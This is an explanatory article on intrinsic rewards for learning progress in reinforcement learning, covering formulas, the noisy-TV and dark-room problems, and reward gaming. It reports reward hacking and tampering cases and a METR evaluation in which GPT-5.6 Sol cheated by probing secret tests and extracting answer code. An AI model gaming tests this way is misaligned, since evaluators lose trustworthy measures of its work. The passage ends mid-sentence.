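# Intrinsic rewards for learning and processing progress, and whether they can be gamed

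## Rewards for learning itself, and what it means to game them

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error from a numerical signal called the reward. Usually the reward depends on a result in the outside world, such as winning a game or finishing a maze. An intrinsic reward depends on the system's own learning or processing, such as predicting better than before, finding a shorter description of what it has seen, or becoming more certain. People seem to have something similar, since many enjoy the moment when something hard becomes clear. Any reward is a stand-in for what its designer wants, so a system can become very good at earning the reward while achieving little of what the designer wanted.

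### Agents, policies and returns

In reinforcement learning, the learner is called an agent, and everything it interacts with is its environment. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) describes a loop in which the agent receives an observation, chooses an action using a rule called its policy, and then receives a new observation. A reward function assigns a number to what happened. The agent's task is to find the policy with the highest expected sum of these rewards over time. The sum is an expected value because chance may affect what follows an action.

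Most versions count later rewards for less than earlier ones. Yuan (2022), in *Intrinsically-Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, writes the resulting quantity, the discounted return, as

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after it, and γ (gamma) a discount factor between 0 and 1. With γ at 0 only the next reward matters. As γ approaches 1 the agent becomes more farsighted. If γ is below 1 and the rewards have an upper limit, the sum stays finite even for an agent that runs for ever. To give a feeling for the size of the effect: at γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives on the twentieth step adds only about 1.35 to the return.

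### Why designers add a reward for learning

An agent improves by repeating what led to reward, so it first has to find some. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) describes two cases where this rarely happens. One is a maze where the only reward is at the exit, and the other is a robot arm that must complete a long sequence of movements before it receives any reward. Random attempts almost never get that far, and until one does, the agent can't tell a good attempt from a bad one.

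*Surprise-Based Intrinsic Motivation for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) summarises an early benchmark in which Duan and colleagues trained simulated robots with a range of standard algorithms. The algorithms did well on many tasks when rewards were frequent, for example in proportion to forward speed. When rewards came only after a complex movement, none of the algorithms scored better than an agent acting at random.

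The usual remedy is to add a second reward that the agent can earn while it explores. In the notation of Hou and colleagues, the total at time t is

r_t = r_t^e + β r_t^i

Here r^e is the extrinsic reward, which the environment gives for a result, and r^i is the intrinsic reward, which the agent generates from its own learning or processing. The weight β sets how much the intrinsic reward counts relative to the extrinsic one. Designers have tried many quantities for r^i, including the size of the agent's prediction errors, the fall in those errors, and the shift in its beliefs. The next section gives their formulas. Some designers leave out the extrinsic reward, and Murphy treats the subject under the heading of "reward-free" learning.

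Adding an intrinsic reward can lead an agent to give up extrinsic reward. Suppose an agent starts in a corner of a maze, twenty steps from an exit that gives an extrinsic reward of 10. The corner gives an intrinsic reward of 1 at every step. Let β be 0.2 and γ be 0.9. Walking straight to the exit is worth about 1.35, as above. Staying in the corner forever is worth 0.2 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 2, so the best policy is never to leave. If β is halved, staying is worth only 1, and the best policy is to walk straight to the exit.

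A bonus that runs out has a milder effect. If β stays at 0.2 but the corner stops giving bonuses after five steps, the best policy is to collect the five bonuses and then leave, for a total of about 1.62. This is why *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends intrinsic rewards that fade to zero once the agent understands its surroundings, and allows for the designer to lower their weight over time. A given signal may not fade at the right moment, and much of the later argument is about whether it does.

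The maze example illustrates a general problem. According to *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (2024), a secondary reward can change which policies are optimal, with unintended and possibly harmful results. Some ways of constructing the secondary reward leave the optimal policies unchanged, but only under certain conditions.

### Proxies and Goodhart's law

The intended goal of a reward is what its designer wants it to bring about or, for an evolved drive, the function the drive served. A proxy is a measurable quantity that the designer rewards instead of the goal itself. Nearly every reward is a proxy to some degree, because few worthwhile goals can be measured directly.

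The general problem with proxies is known as Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart. Writing on monetary policy in 1975, he remarked that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. According to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), Keith Hoskin reformulated the remark in 1996 and Marilyn Strathern popularized it in 1997. The common version is "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

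*Embedded Agency* (2019) distinguishes two ways a proxy can fail. The first is that it may be an imperfect guide to the goal. A basketball coach who picks players by height alone will get tall players, some of whom play badly. This is fairly easy to allow for, since the coach can estimate how well height predicts ability. The second failure is harder to handle, and occurs when selecting hard for the proxy leads to situations unlike any in which it tracked the goal. Exam results are ordinarily a good measure of what pupils know, but they become much less reliable once the stakes are high enough for pupils to cheat, and past records will not have prepared the teacher for the change.

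Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often this happens to artificial agents. They generated several kinds of small environments (grids, branching trees, random networks of states) and randomly drew two reward functions for each. They used one as the true reward and mixed in increasing amounts of the other to make a series of worsening proxies. Then they optimised each proxy progressively harder and tracked the true reward. In 19.3 per cent of the experiments, the true reward first rose with the proxy and later fell. This figure should not be applied to practical systems, whose designers do not choose rewards at random. The experiments do show that the effect can occur without a clever or malicious agent, though in many runs the true reward kept rising.

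### Reward hacking and reward tampering

Reward hacking means raising the proxy in ways that do not serve the intended goal, or that harm it. The agent that never leaves its corner of the maze is an example. *BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024) applies the term in this sense to intrinsic rewards, where the agent settles on behaviour that maximises the combined reward to the detriment of the real one. There is also a formal definition, which has some surprising consequences, but the informal one is enough for now.

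*Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes the best-known example of gaming a reward. OpenAI had trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most people take the aim to be finishing the race quickly and ahead of the others. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress round the course, and the researchers assumed that the score would reflect the race well enough. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each pass to when they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way along the track, it scored on average 20 per cent higher than human players.

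Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, attribute the failure to badly designed "shaping", the practice of rewarding steps towards a result as well as the result itself. An intrinsic reward is similar, because it rewards something that ought to lead to success later. A loop that earned the reward without leading to success would be the same kind of failure.

The boat did not alter the scoring system, and every point it collected counted under the rules. In reward tampering, by contrast, the agent raises its reward by altering the process that computes it or the inputs to that process. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) gives examples of both. In an example of the first kind, rats with an electrode in the brain's pleasure centre pressed a button to stimulate it, and forgot to eat and sleep. The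 other two examples involve inputs. A hypothetical self-driving car finds a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to have arrived, and stops driving. In a simple grid world, an agent that should push diamonds into a goal area can instead stick pictures of diamonds over its camera lens.

What counts as tampering depends on where one draws the boundary of the reward process, as Everitt and colleagues acknowledge, and on which influences the designer meant to allow. The boundary is clear enough for a game score. It is harder to draw for a learning reward, which is computed from the agent's own predictions, memory or confidence, because learning is meant to change all of these. An agent changes the process that produces its reward when it improves its predictor, as its designer intended, but also when it spoils its predictor in order to repair it later. Everitt and colleagues leave the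 incentives created by intrinsic objectives to future work.

More capable systems still game their measures. In June 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published its assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). METR's main measure is the "50% time horizon", the length of task that a model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR calculates this from over a hundred coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a whole day. METR counts it as cheating when a model gains by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model that METR had tested in the same set-up. In one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to get information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted source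 code that contained the expected answer.

The result depends almost entirely on how METR treats these attempts. If they count as failures, which is METR's normal practice, the time horizon is about 11.3 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5 to 40. If they count as successes, it is over 270 hours. Excluding them gives 71 hours, but the interval widens to between 13 and 11,400 because some of the most informative tasks then have no data left. METR regards none of the three as a robust measurement, and adds that the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats. The time horizon is a test score that nobody was training the model on at the time, so the case is not direct evidence about rewards. It does show how much a score can depend on the definition of cheating, even though METR had such a definition and a task that the model had either solved or not.

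### What the learning is for

When the reward is for learning, the honest result is often less clear. The designer may want success at a task and see learning as a means to it, or may want an accurate model of the world, however it is later used. The designer may also want something people value, such as useful information or a pupil's lasting interest in a subject. These aims often go together, but a system can achieve one without the others.

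Lidayan and colleagues separate the first two by measuring the value of information, which they define as the increase in the return an ideal agent can expect from its current state because of what it has learned. An hour of television may add to an agent's knowledge but still have zero value if nothing in it helps the agent get more reward. Searching a part of a maze that turns out to be empty has positive value because it leaves less of the maze to search. Even useful information may not be worth gathering. In one of their examples, a caterpillar hatches on a weed near a bush that has a one in ten chance of being the better food. Looking at the bush would improve the caterpillar's knowledge of its surroundings, but if it discounts the future heavily enough, its best policy is to stay on the weed and eat.

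A system can also serve people badly even when its model is accurate and it succeeds at its task. Everitt and colleagues mention the hypothesis that social media algorithms influence users' emotional states to generate more "likes". If that is true, such an algorithm may predict its users well and meet its target without providing the useful content it was meant to provide. Rewarding good prediction might make this worse, because one way to predict people better is to make them more predictable.

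Suppose a teacher gives a pupil a star each time she says "now I get it". She spends the week on a book about prime numbers and honestly earns twenty stars. She now knows more about numbers and wants to read on, but on Friday she fails a test on fractions. The stars worked if the teacher wanted her to understand some mathematics accurately or to like the subject, but not if he wanted her to pass the test, because they drew her away from studying fractions.

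Now suppose that she learns to divide fractions by turning the second one upside down and multiplying. It works every time, the star follows, and she passes on Friday, but she has no idea why the rule holds. This time the stars have served the test and done little for her understanding. She may also read through a worked example, find each line obvious, say "now I get it" and mean it, and be unable to do the same sum the next morning. That star served none of the three aims, though she told no lie. (Taking a sheet of stars from the teacher's desk would be tampering.)

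An agent may be able to earn a reward for learning without doing the learning its designer wanted, even when the reward is for improvement. Such a reward does seem harder to game than the points in the boat race. Hou and colleagues reason that an agent makes no progress on something unlearnable, so a reward for progress gives it no reason to stay there. But progress is always made on some material, from some starting point and by some measure, and an agent may be able to influence all three. The pupil with the prime numbers chose her own material. If her teacher keeps no record of earlier stars, she can also forget on Tuesday what she understood on Monday, then earn another star by understanding it again on Wednesday.

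## How learning and processing progress are measured

Most intrinsic rewards begin with a prediction. The agent's model gives a probability to each thing that might happen next, and the agent then finds out what does happen. A convenient unit for the error is the bit. If the model gave probability p to what happened, the error is

e = −log₂ p

If the model gave the actual outcome a probability of one half, its prediction error is 1 bit. If it gave that outcome a probability of 1 in 16, the error is 4 bits, and if it was certain and right, the error is zero. The error is also the length of an efficient record of the outcome, so an agent that predicts better can store its experience in less space.

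Suppose someone spends an hour on each of four activities. The table gives invented figures for the average error, in bits per note, pixel, move or word.

| Activity | Error before | Error after | Fall in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A song the person has mastered | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Television static | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| A learnable game | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| An advanced text | 7 | 7 | 0 |

Each pixel of the static takes 8 bits to encode because it is one of 256 shades of grey chosen at random, and practice can't reduce that number. The text is hard because the reader lacks the necessary background and can't acquire it in an hour. A level signal rewards the agent for how high or low the error is now, while a progress signal rewards it for how the error has changed.

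### High error and low error

The simplest level signal is the prediction error. Jürgen Schmidhuber, an early researcher on artificial curiosity, proposed it in 1990 and 1991. For a model that predicts a number, Linke, Ady and colleagues (2020) write the error in *Adapting Behavior via Intrinsic Reward* as δ = c − ĉ, where c is the observed value and ĉ is the predicted value. The reward is either |δ|, the size of the error regardless of its direction, or δ², which gives more weight to large errors.

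The reasoning is that a large error marks something the agent has yet to learn. *Bootstrapping Developmental AIs* (2023) describes early systems that worked this way. One model, M, predicts the result of an action, and another, metaM, predicts how wrong M will be. The agent takes the action for which metaM predicts the largest error. This works if M can learn how the environment behaves, but fails if the environment is too complex for M. In the table, such an agent would choose the static both before and after the hour. Researchers call this weakness the noisy television problem. Without the static, the agent would choose the text, where it also learns nothing.

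The opposite level signal, r = −e, rewards low error, or ease. An agent with this reward would choose the song. *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention, Curiosity & Creativity* (Schmidhuber, 2007) bases a theory of beauty on ease. In this theory, the most beautiful of several comparable patterns is the one with the shortest description, given what the observer already knows. Mathematicians, for example, admire a short proof. But Schmidhuber distinguishes beauty from interest, since a face or a proof can remain beautiful after it has become boring.

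### Learning progress

In 1991 Schmidhuber also proposed a reward for improvement. Linke and colleagues write it as

r_t = |δ_{t−1}| − |δ_t|

where the subscript t marks the latest prediction and t−1 the one before. The reward is positive if the latest error is the smaller of the two. In the table, with the error before and after the hour in place of two successive errors, the game earns 1 and everything else earns 0.

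Single errors depend partly on luck, so later versions compare averages. The best known comes from Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007), in *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development*, who called their mechanism Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity. In simplified notation, learning progress is

LP_t = ē_{t−τ} − ē_t

where ē_t is the average of the most recent errors and ē_{t−τ} is the same average τ (tau) steps earlier. *Curiosity and Metacognition* (2026) describes the design as two loops. The lower loop acts and updates the model. The upper loop tracks the fall in error, turns it into a reward and selects what to try next. It favours activities with high estimated progress but leaves some of the choice to chance, because the agent may otherwise never discover that a neglected activity has become learnable.

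Researchers disagree on how to count a rise in error. Suppose four successive errors are 4, 3, 4 and 3 bits. Signed progress subtracts the rise, so the total is 1 − 1 + 1 = 1, the difference between the first error and the last. Clipped progress counts the rise as zero, so the total is 2. A third version takes the absolute value of each change, so the rise counts as a gain and the total is 3.

One system in *Boredom-driven curious learning by Homeo-Heterostatic Value Gradients* (2018) uses the signed fall in the model's squared error from one update to the next. By contrast, the robot in *Intrinsic Motivation and Episodic Memories for Robot Exploration of High-Dimensional Sensory Spaces* (2020) scores each goal by tanh(|PE(t) − PE(t−1)|), where PE is the prediction error and tanh squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. A goal on which the robot is getting worse therefore scores as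 highly as one on which it is improving by the same amount. *Curiosity and Metacognition* describes the measure from Oudeyer and colleagues as a reward proportional to the decrease in error, while Linke and colleagues give a formula for it with squared errors and an absolute value. They also warn that taking absolute values requires care, since designers probably don't want to reward a model for getting worse.

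Competence progress is the same subtraction applied to skill. If a robot picked up a cup in 2 of its first 10 attempts and in 6 of the next 10, its competence progress is 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. Andrew Stout and Andrew Barto proposed a reward of this kind in 2010. Competence progress can differ sharply from progress in prediction, because a robot may learn to predict perfectly that it will drop the cup without getting better at picking it up. The table has no figures for skill, so it can't show which activity an agent with this reward would choose.

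### Information gain

Some agents keep a set of hypotheses about the world and a degree of belief in each. For such an agent, learning means a change in belief, and the usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the new beliefs from the old:

IG = KL(posterior ‖ prior) = Σ_h P(h | d) log₂ [P(h | d) / P(h)]

Here h is a hypothesis and d is the new data. P(h) is the agent's belief in h before seeing the data (the prior), P(h | d) is its belief afterwards (the posterior), and Σ_h is the sum over all hypotheses. *Reinforcement Driven Information Acquisition in Non-Deterministic Environments* (Storck, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, 1995) uses this quantity as a reward. Its agent acts in an environment where chance affects the results of its actions, and it chooses the action sequences with the highest expected information gain.

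For example, an agent might think a coin is equally likely to be fair or to have two heads. If it sees tails, it knows that the coin is fair, and the information gain is 1 bit. If it sees heads, its belief in two heads rises from 1/2 to 2/3, and the gain is only about 0.08 bits. Before the toss, it expects heads with probability 3/4, so the expected gain is ¾ × 0.08 + ¼ × 1, or about 0.31 bits. Once the agent is sure that the coin is fair, each toss still produces 1 bit of prediction error but no information gain.

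The order of the two distributions matters. Swapping the posterior and the prior would make the gain from tails infinite, because the agent would be comparing a belief of one half with a belief of zero.

Information gain measures how much the agent's beliefs change, whether or not they become more accurate. If the coin is fair and lands heads, the agent's belief moves away from the truth, but the agent still earns 0.08 bits. Linke and colleagues therefore treat rewards of this type as measuring the amount of learning, and reserve "learning progress" for improvement. An hour with the advanced text did not improve the reader's predictions, but it may have changed some of the reader's beliefs about the subject. If so, an agent rewarded for information gain would have some reason to keep reading.

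### Compression progress

Schmidhuber's best-known proposal rewards an agent for finding a shorter description of its past. The formula in Schmidhuber (2008), *Driven by Compression Progress*, is

r_int(t+1) = C(p(t), h(≤t+1)) − C(p(t+1), h(≤t+1))

where r_int is the intrinsic reward, p(t) is the agent's compression program at time t, and p(t+1) is the program after a further step of learning. The history h(≤t+1) contains all the agent's observations, actions and rewards so far. C measures how well a program compresses that history, and in the simplest version it is a length in bits. The reward is the number of bits saved. Another version of C adds the logarithm of the running time, so that a program twice as fast is worth as much as one that is a bit shorter.

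The formula uses the length that the agent's own program achieves, because no general method can find the shortest possible description. Newton's law of gravity, for example, takes only a few lines but greatly shortens the record of every falling apple. Einstein's general relativity shortened the record further by accounting for deviations from Newton's predictions. Schmidhuber reserves the word "discovery" for an unusually large reduction in length.

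Compression progress differs from learning progress because it also counts the length of the model, as Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026) point out in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*. Suppose the person in the table has a record of 1,000 moves. The old model encodes each move in 4 bits and the new one in 3, so the record shrinks from 4,000 bits to 3,000. If the new model is 200 bits longer than the old one, the compression progress is 800 bits. If it is 1,000 bits longer because it has memorised some of the moves, the compression progress is zero, even though the error per move has fallen by 1 bit.

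*Driven by Compression Progress* presents the formula as a general theory of curiosity. The agent stores everything it observes, spends part of its computing time compressing this record, and learns to act in ways that let it compress the record further. An agent that stays in the dark can compress its history almost completely, and an agent in front of white noise can hardly compress it at all. Both are bored, because neither can make further progress. Likewise, a listener should choose a song that is unfamiliar but has patterns he can soon pick up, rather than one he has just heard ten times or one in a wholly strange style. Schmidhuber extends the account to infants, mathematicians, artists and comedians.

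Most of the support for these wider claims comes from examples like the two songs, which fit the theory but would also fit other accounts of curiosity. *Driven by Compression Progress* states openly that its agent design assumes a better explanation of the past can only help the agent predict the future and solve external tasks. It sets aside the possibility that curiosity does harm. The formula also doesn't require the regularities to come from the world, so an agent might be able to gain reward by encrypting data and then decoding them.

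### Why an agent has to estimate its progress

Progress is harder to measure than it looks in the table, because a real agent has only a series of individual errors. To turn these errors into a measure, the designer has to choose a time window, a baseline and a set of data.

A short averaging window makes the measure noisy, while a long one makes it slow to respond. Suppose an agent's error drops suddenly from 4 bits to 3 and stays there. The agent measures progress by comparing the average of its last ten errors with the same average five attempts earlier. Measured progress peaks at 0.5 bits, half the true improvement, and returns to zero only on the fifteenth attempt after the drop. Until then, the agent keeps collecting reward for something it has already learned.

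Whether slow learning is visible also depends on the length of the window. The reader's error on the advanced text might fall to 5 bits after a hundred hours, but over one hour the text looks the same as the static.

The baseline is the earlier performance that the agent tries to beat. After errors of 4, 3 and 4 bits, a return to 3 is an improvement of 1 bit on the last attempt but no improvement on the best one. Designers can also measure improvement as a proportion. If the error on the song fell from 0.1 to 0.05 bits, that would be a 50% reduction, compared with 25% for the game, so an agent rewarded for proportional progress would go back to the song.

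The choice of data matters because the error can fall without learning. A player who moves to an easier level of the game will predict better straight away. Schmidhuber therefore requires the agent to test the old and new compressors on the same history. This removes the effect of switching to easier material, though the agent's own actions still determine what goes into the history. A stricter method is a sealed test, which uses data fixed in advance that the agent cannot choose, alter or train on.

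According to *Driven by Compression Progress*, testing a compressor on the whole history may take many steps, so the reward can arrive long after the actions that earned it. The agent must then work out which actions those were. It must also allow for the rewards to shrink as the material becomes familiar, and standard reinforcement learning algorithms are not guaranteed to do this well.

Researchers have not agreed on a formula for learning progress. Linke and colleagues compared 14 intrinsic rewards in simulations and observed that most earlier studies had each shown only that one particular reward was useful. They wrote that it was still unclear which measure would work best when the environment gives little or no reward of its own. Saying that an agent "maximises learning progress" is therefore incomplete without the window, the baseline, the data and the treatment of losses.

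### Predicting progress before doing the work

An agent can measure its progress on something only after spending time on it, so it needs a forecast to decide what to study next. Herrmann and Schmidhuber define the interestingness of an object as the compression progress the agent can expect from further effort on it. They give three reasons why learning such forecasts from experience is hard: the correct forecast changes as the agent learns, each example may require a whole round of training, and it is difficult to tell which data produced an improvement.

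They ask instead whether the history of progress on an object is enough to predict what comes next. They join the new object to the agent's compressed experience and consider the shortest program that can reproduce the result within a given running time. A longer time limit may allow a shorter program. Each sudden drop in length is a breakthrough, and the gap since the last drop is the stagnation length.

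In their main result, the probability of another breakthrough is roughly

2^−(t − m̂)

where m̂ is the point at which the last drop occurred and t is the point that the search has now reached. (The exact result also has a correction in the exponent, which grows with the logarithm of the length of the data.) Ten more units without a breakthrough make another one about a thousand times less likely. The size and number of earlier breakthroughs hardly matter. This is a different rule from the one most learning-progress agents follow, since they usually prefer the activity with the largest recent improvement.

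t and m̂ are measured in bits of complexity rather than time. Converting them into running time requires the Busy Beaver function, which gives the longest time a program of a given length can run before it stops. This function grows faster than any function a computer can calculate, and Herrmann and Schmidhuber acknowledge that most of the running times in their theory are physically impossible.

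The progress an agent should expect also depends on what kind of data the world contains. The Length Prior, the Algorithmic Prior and the Speed Prior are three assumptions about this. The Length Prior treats the data as random typing, the Algorithmic Prior treats them as the output of a randomly typed program, and the Speed Prior also makes slow programs unlikely. Suppose the shortest description so far is 100 bits long, the search has reached descriptions of 20 bits, and the agent then finds a shorter one. It will save about 2 bits under the Length Prior and about 40 under the Algorithmic Prior. Under the Speed Prior, the agent should expect almost no further progress, because a better description would probably have turned up already.

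To see whether the pattern holds for realistic running times, they tested it on three simple computing systems. They ran about 120 million programs in 2-Tag systems, which repeatedly rewrite a string of letters; about 34 million on Rule 110, a row of cells that update according to their neighbours; and about 2.3 billion in Brainfuck, a programming language with eight instructions, of which they used seven. Each program could run for up to 100,000 steps. For outputs that several programs produced at different speeds, they recorded how the length of the shortest program fell as the time limit rose. In all three systems, the average remaining progress shrank as the stagnation length increased. The Speed Prior was less pessimistic than in the theory, especially for Rule 110.

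These tests support the view that recent progress helps predict further progress, at least for the outputs of very short programs. None of them involved a system that learns. The researchers ran every program up to a fixed length, whereas a neural network follows a single path through training and may miss a better description. Herrmann and Schmidhuber argue that a well-calibrated system should stay close to the theoretical limit, and they describe how training, step-by-step reasoning and larger models might fit the same theory, but they did not test this.

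A real learner can also get stuck for reasons unrelated to the material. Under a rule based on stagnation alone, the reader of the advanced text would give up after an hour without progress, even though a week spent on the prerequisites might make the text easy. Herrmann and Schmidhuber expect the whole history of progress to matter in structured subjects, where a long and steady run of discoveries seldom stops abruptly. No agent in their tests used its forecast to choose what to study, so it remains open whether an agent could learn to raise the forecast without making the progress.

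## Noise and monotony: which measures trap an agent

Rewarding an agent for high prediction error draws it towards noise, while rewarding it for low prediction error draws it towards places where nothing happens. Engineers have seen artificial agents drawn to noise, but the attraction to monotony is best known as an objection to a theory of the brain. In principle, rewarding an agent for improving its predictions should avoid both problems.

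### The noisy television

Suppose an agent predicts the roll of a die with a single number, and its reward is the square of its error. If it starts by guessing 1, the reward averages 9.17. With practice it learns to guess 3.5, the average roll, and the average reward falls to 2.92. The 6.25 that disappeared came from epistemic uncertainty, which is due to the agent's ignorance and shrinks as it gathers data. The remaining 2.92 comes from aleatoric uncertainty, which is due to chance, so no amount of practice reduces it.

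An agent can't tell from the size of a prediction error what caused it. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018) lists four possible causes: the predictor has seen too few similar examples; the thing it predicts is random; the predictor lacks necessary information or is too simple for the task; or training failed to find the best available solution. Error is a good guide to where to explore only when it comes from a shortage of examples, but in practice all four causes contribute.

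Hou and colleagues distinguish a noisy television that is already on from one that the agent switches on with a remote control. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, point out that noise attracts an agent rewarded for prediction error even if the agent's model is perfect. Its expected reward is then the entropy of what happens next (the average surprise, in bits), so it seeks out the most random events it can find. Events that are not truly random can also attract the agent if a weak model or hidden information makes them just as unpredictable to it.

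Burda and colleagues tested the idea in a maze. Their agents earned the intrinsic reward

r_t = ‖f(x_t, a_t) − φ(x_{t+1})‖²

where x_t is the current image, a_t is the action, and f is the model that predicts what follows. The function φ (phi) reduces the next image to a shorter list of features, because small irrelevant details tend to dominate the error when a model predicts every pixel. In one version, φ was a neural network with random weights that the researchers never trained. In the other, they trained φ by having a network guess, from two successive images, which action the agent had taken between them. Features learned in this way should capture what the agent controls and ignore things like passing clouds. This second design is the intrinsic curiosity module, which Deepak Pathak and colleagues introduced in 2017.

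The maze had nine rooms. The agent started in the room furthest from the goal and could move forwards, turn 15 degrees left or right, or do nothing. It received an extrinsic reward of 1 for reaching the goal and nothing otherwise. Agents with only this reward never found the goal, while agents that also had the curiosity reward typically learned to reach it every time. The researchers then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an extra action that changed the channel at random. Learning slowed drastically with both kinds of features, though in long runs some agents eventually reached the goal consistently.

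The television was therefore a serious distraction but not always a permanent trap, at least when the agent also had an extrinsic reward. The result shows the effect but measures its size only roughly, because curves in the study average only three runs unless otherwise stated. The learned features probably failed to help because the agent itself changed the channel, so the new picture helped identify the action it had taken. *Episodic Curiosity through Reachability* (2018) reports a similar finding from another simulated maze, where the ability to fire distracted the agent. The paper's method rewards observations that are many steps away from earlier ones. Firing leads to an observation only one step away, and the researchers did not see the same dramatic firing with this reward.

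Random network distillation tries to remove the noise from the prediction problem altogether. The agent has a target network with fixed random weights, which turns each observation into a list of numbers, and a second network that learns to predict those numbers. *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) gives the reward as

r_t = ‖Φ^T(s_t) − Φ^P(s_t)‖²

where s_t is the current state, Φ^T is the target network and Φ^P is the predictor. The same observation always produces the same target, so there is no chance left to predict, and the designer can make the predictor powerful enough to match the target. The error should then be high only for unfamiliar observations.

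Static is still difficult because each new frame is an observation the agent has never seen. The predictor has to learn the target's response to static in general before the reward fades. According to *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025), how quickly the reward falls with repeated visits is not well defined, since it depends on how the network learns. *Self-supervised network distillation* adds that the method needs a suitable random network to start with, and that the reward can eventually vanish because the predictor has learned to generalise.

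### The dark room

An agent rewarded for low prediction error has no reason to watch static, but it may also have no reason to do anything else. This problem arises in predictive processing, a family of theories in which the brain's central aim is to minimise prediction error. The most ambitious version, the free-energy principle associated with Karl Friston, holds that every living thing acts to keep down its free energy, which sets an upper limit on surprise. Surprise here is −log₂ p, the same formula as prediction error in bits.

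Critics object that an animal that wanted to avoid surprise would find a dark, quiet room and stay there. Friston, Thornton and Clark (2012) discuss this objection in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem*, written as a conversation between a physicist, an information theorist and a philosopher. Sun and Firestone, in *The Dark Room Problem*, note that hunger in a dark room is easy to predict, following an argument by the philosopher Colin Klein. Hunger therefore need not make the animal leave, because it can predict that it will get hungrier without wanting to eat.

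Friston replies that the objection confuses two quantities. H(s) is the entropy of the sensations alone and measures how much they vary. H(s | m) is the average surprise of those sensations to an agent with the model m. Suppose an animal's model gives darkness a probability of 1/64 and divides the rest equally among eight daylight scenes. Sensations in the dark room don't vary, so H(s) is zero, but each moment of darkness carries 6 bits of surprise. Outside, the eight scenes vary and H(s) is 3 bits, but each moment carries only slightly more than 3 bits of surprise, so the animal should leave the room. A species that evolved in caves would have a different model and should stay. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* uses the same distinction to dismiss the dark room as a misunderstanding of the word "surprise".

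This reply works only if the animal keeps expecting daylight. If it learns from experience, each hour in the dark makes darkness seem more probable, until another hour there produces almost no prediction error. Sun and Firestone raise the same difficulty about thirst. A thirsty person who predicts that she will drink can remove the error by finding water or by predicting that she won't drink, and changing the prediction may be easier. Some predictions might be impossible to revise, but people do go without water when it is unsafe or when they are fasting. If an exception is added for each such case, the prediction only describes what people do and no longer explains why they do it.

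Sun and Firestone compare the reply to the behaviourist B. F. Skinner's use of "self-reinforcement" to explain activities such as talking to oneself. Noam Chomsky objected that such an explanation was either false or could fit any behaviour. Saying that people leave dark rooms because they predict they will leave seems open to the same objection. The information theorist in the 2012 conversation similarly complains that the theory is true by definition if an agent may have any model, and that it implies an agent with no substantial model should shut out its senses. Friston and colleagues have the physicist openly accept the circularity. He says dark-room agents can exist only if something can survive indefinitely in a dark room, and compares this to the apparent circularity of explaining survival by fitness.

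Two further replies appeared in 2020. In *Controlled Optimism*, Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark argue that some predictions carry enough weight to make the agent act on them. Basic predictions about the body have this weight from birth, while others gain it through habit or from other people. According to Sun and Firestone's summary, agents therefore predict favourable outcomes, such as a full stomach, and then act to make them true. In *Curious Inferences*, Seth, Millidge and colleagues argue that an agent minimising error over the long term will explore, because surprises now allow better predictions later.

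In their answer, *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, Sun and Firestone imagine a dark room with an intravenous drip and a thermostat. Every bodily prediction comes true there, but most people would still want to leave. The optimistic predictions could also include seeing friends or going on hikes, but these are favourable only because the person wants them, and the theory was supposed to do without separate desires. People also try to prevent things they predict. Someone who expects to drink too much at a party may bring less cash, whereas an agent that acts to fulfil its predictions ought to drink more. Sun and Firestone also ask how long the long term is meant to be, and what predictive benefit a dying patient gets from a long-awaited trip.

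Klein concludes in *What do predictive coders want?* that the proposed solutions either don't fit the evidence or require too much computation. The free-energy principle might avoid these objections, but only as a highly idealised model that is literally false. The dispute about the brain is still open, partly because the two sides disagree about whether the principle is supposed to be testable.

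The designer of an artificial agent can fix its model so that darkness always remains improbable, and a reward for low surprise will then make the agent leave a dark room. But the fixed probabilities act as an extrinsic reward, since the designer gives a high probability to whatever states the agent ought to be in. If the model learns from experience instead, a reward for low error still leads the agent to the dark room. The reply that appeals to long-term prediction also changes the reward, because an agent that accepts errors now to predict better later is already seeking improvement.

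### A reward for improvement, step by step

Learning Progress Monitoring is the method that Hou and colleagues propose for rewarding improvement directly. They took the idea from evidence that people monitor their own progress, which a later section examines. The method uses two neural networks and works as follows:

1. A dynamics model predicts the next observation from the current observation and action. The agent measures the error as ε = log(MSE), where MSE is the squared error averaged over all the numbers in the observation, such as the pixels of an image.
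2. The agent keeps its most recent errors in a queue of fixed length, together with the observation and action that came before each one.
3. After a set number of steps, it retrains the dynamics model on the observations it has stored. It also trains the error model on the queue. Since the errors in the queue come from before the update, the error model learns how large an error to expect from the old dynamics model.
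4. At each following step, the agent subtracts the new model's actual error from the old model's expected error.

The reward is therefore

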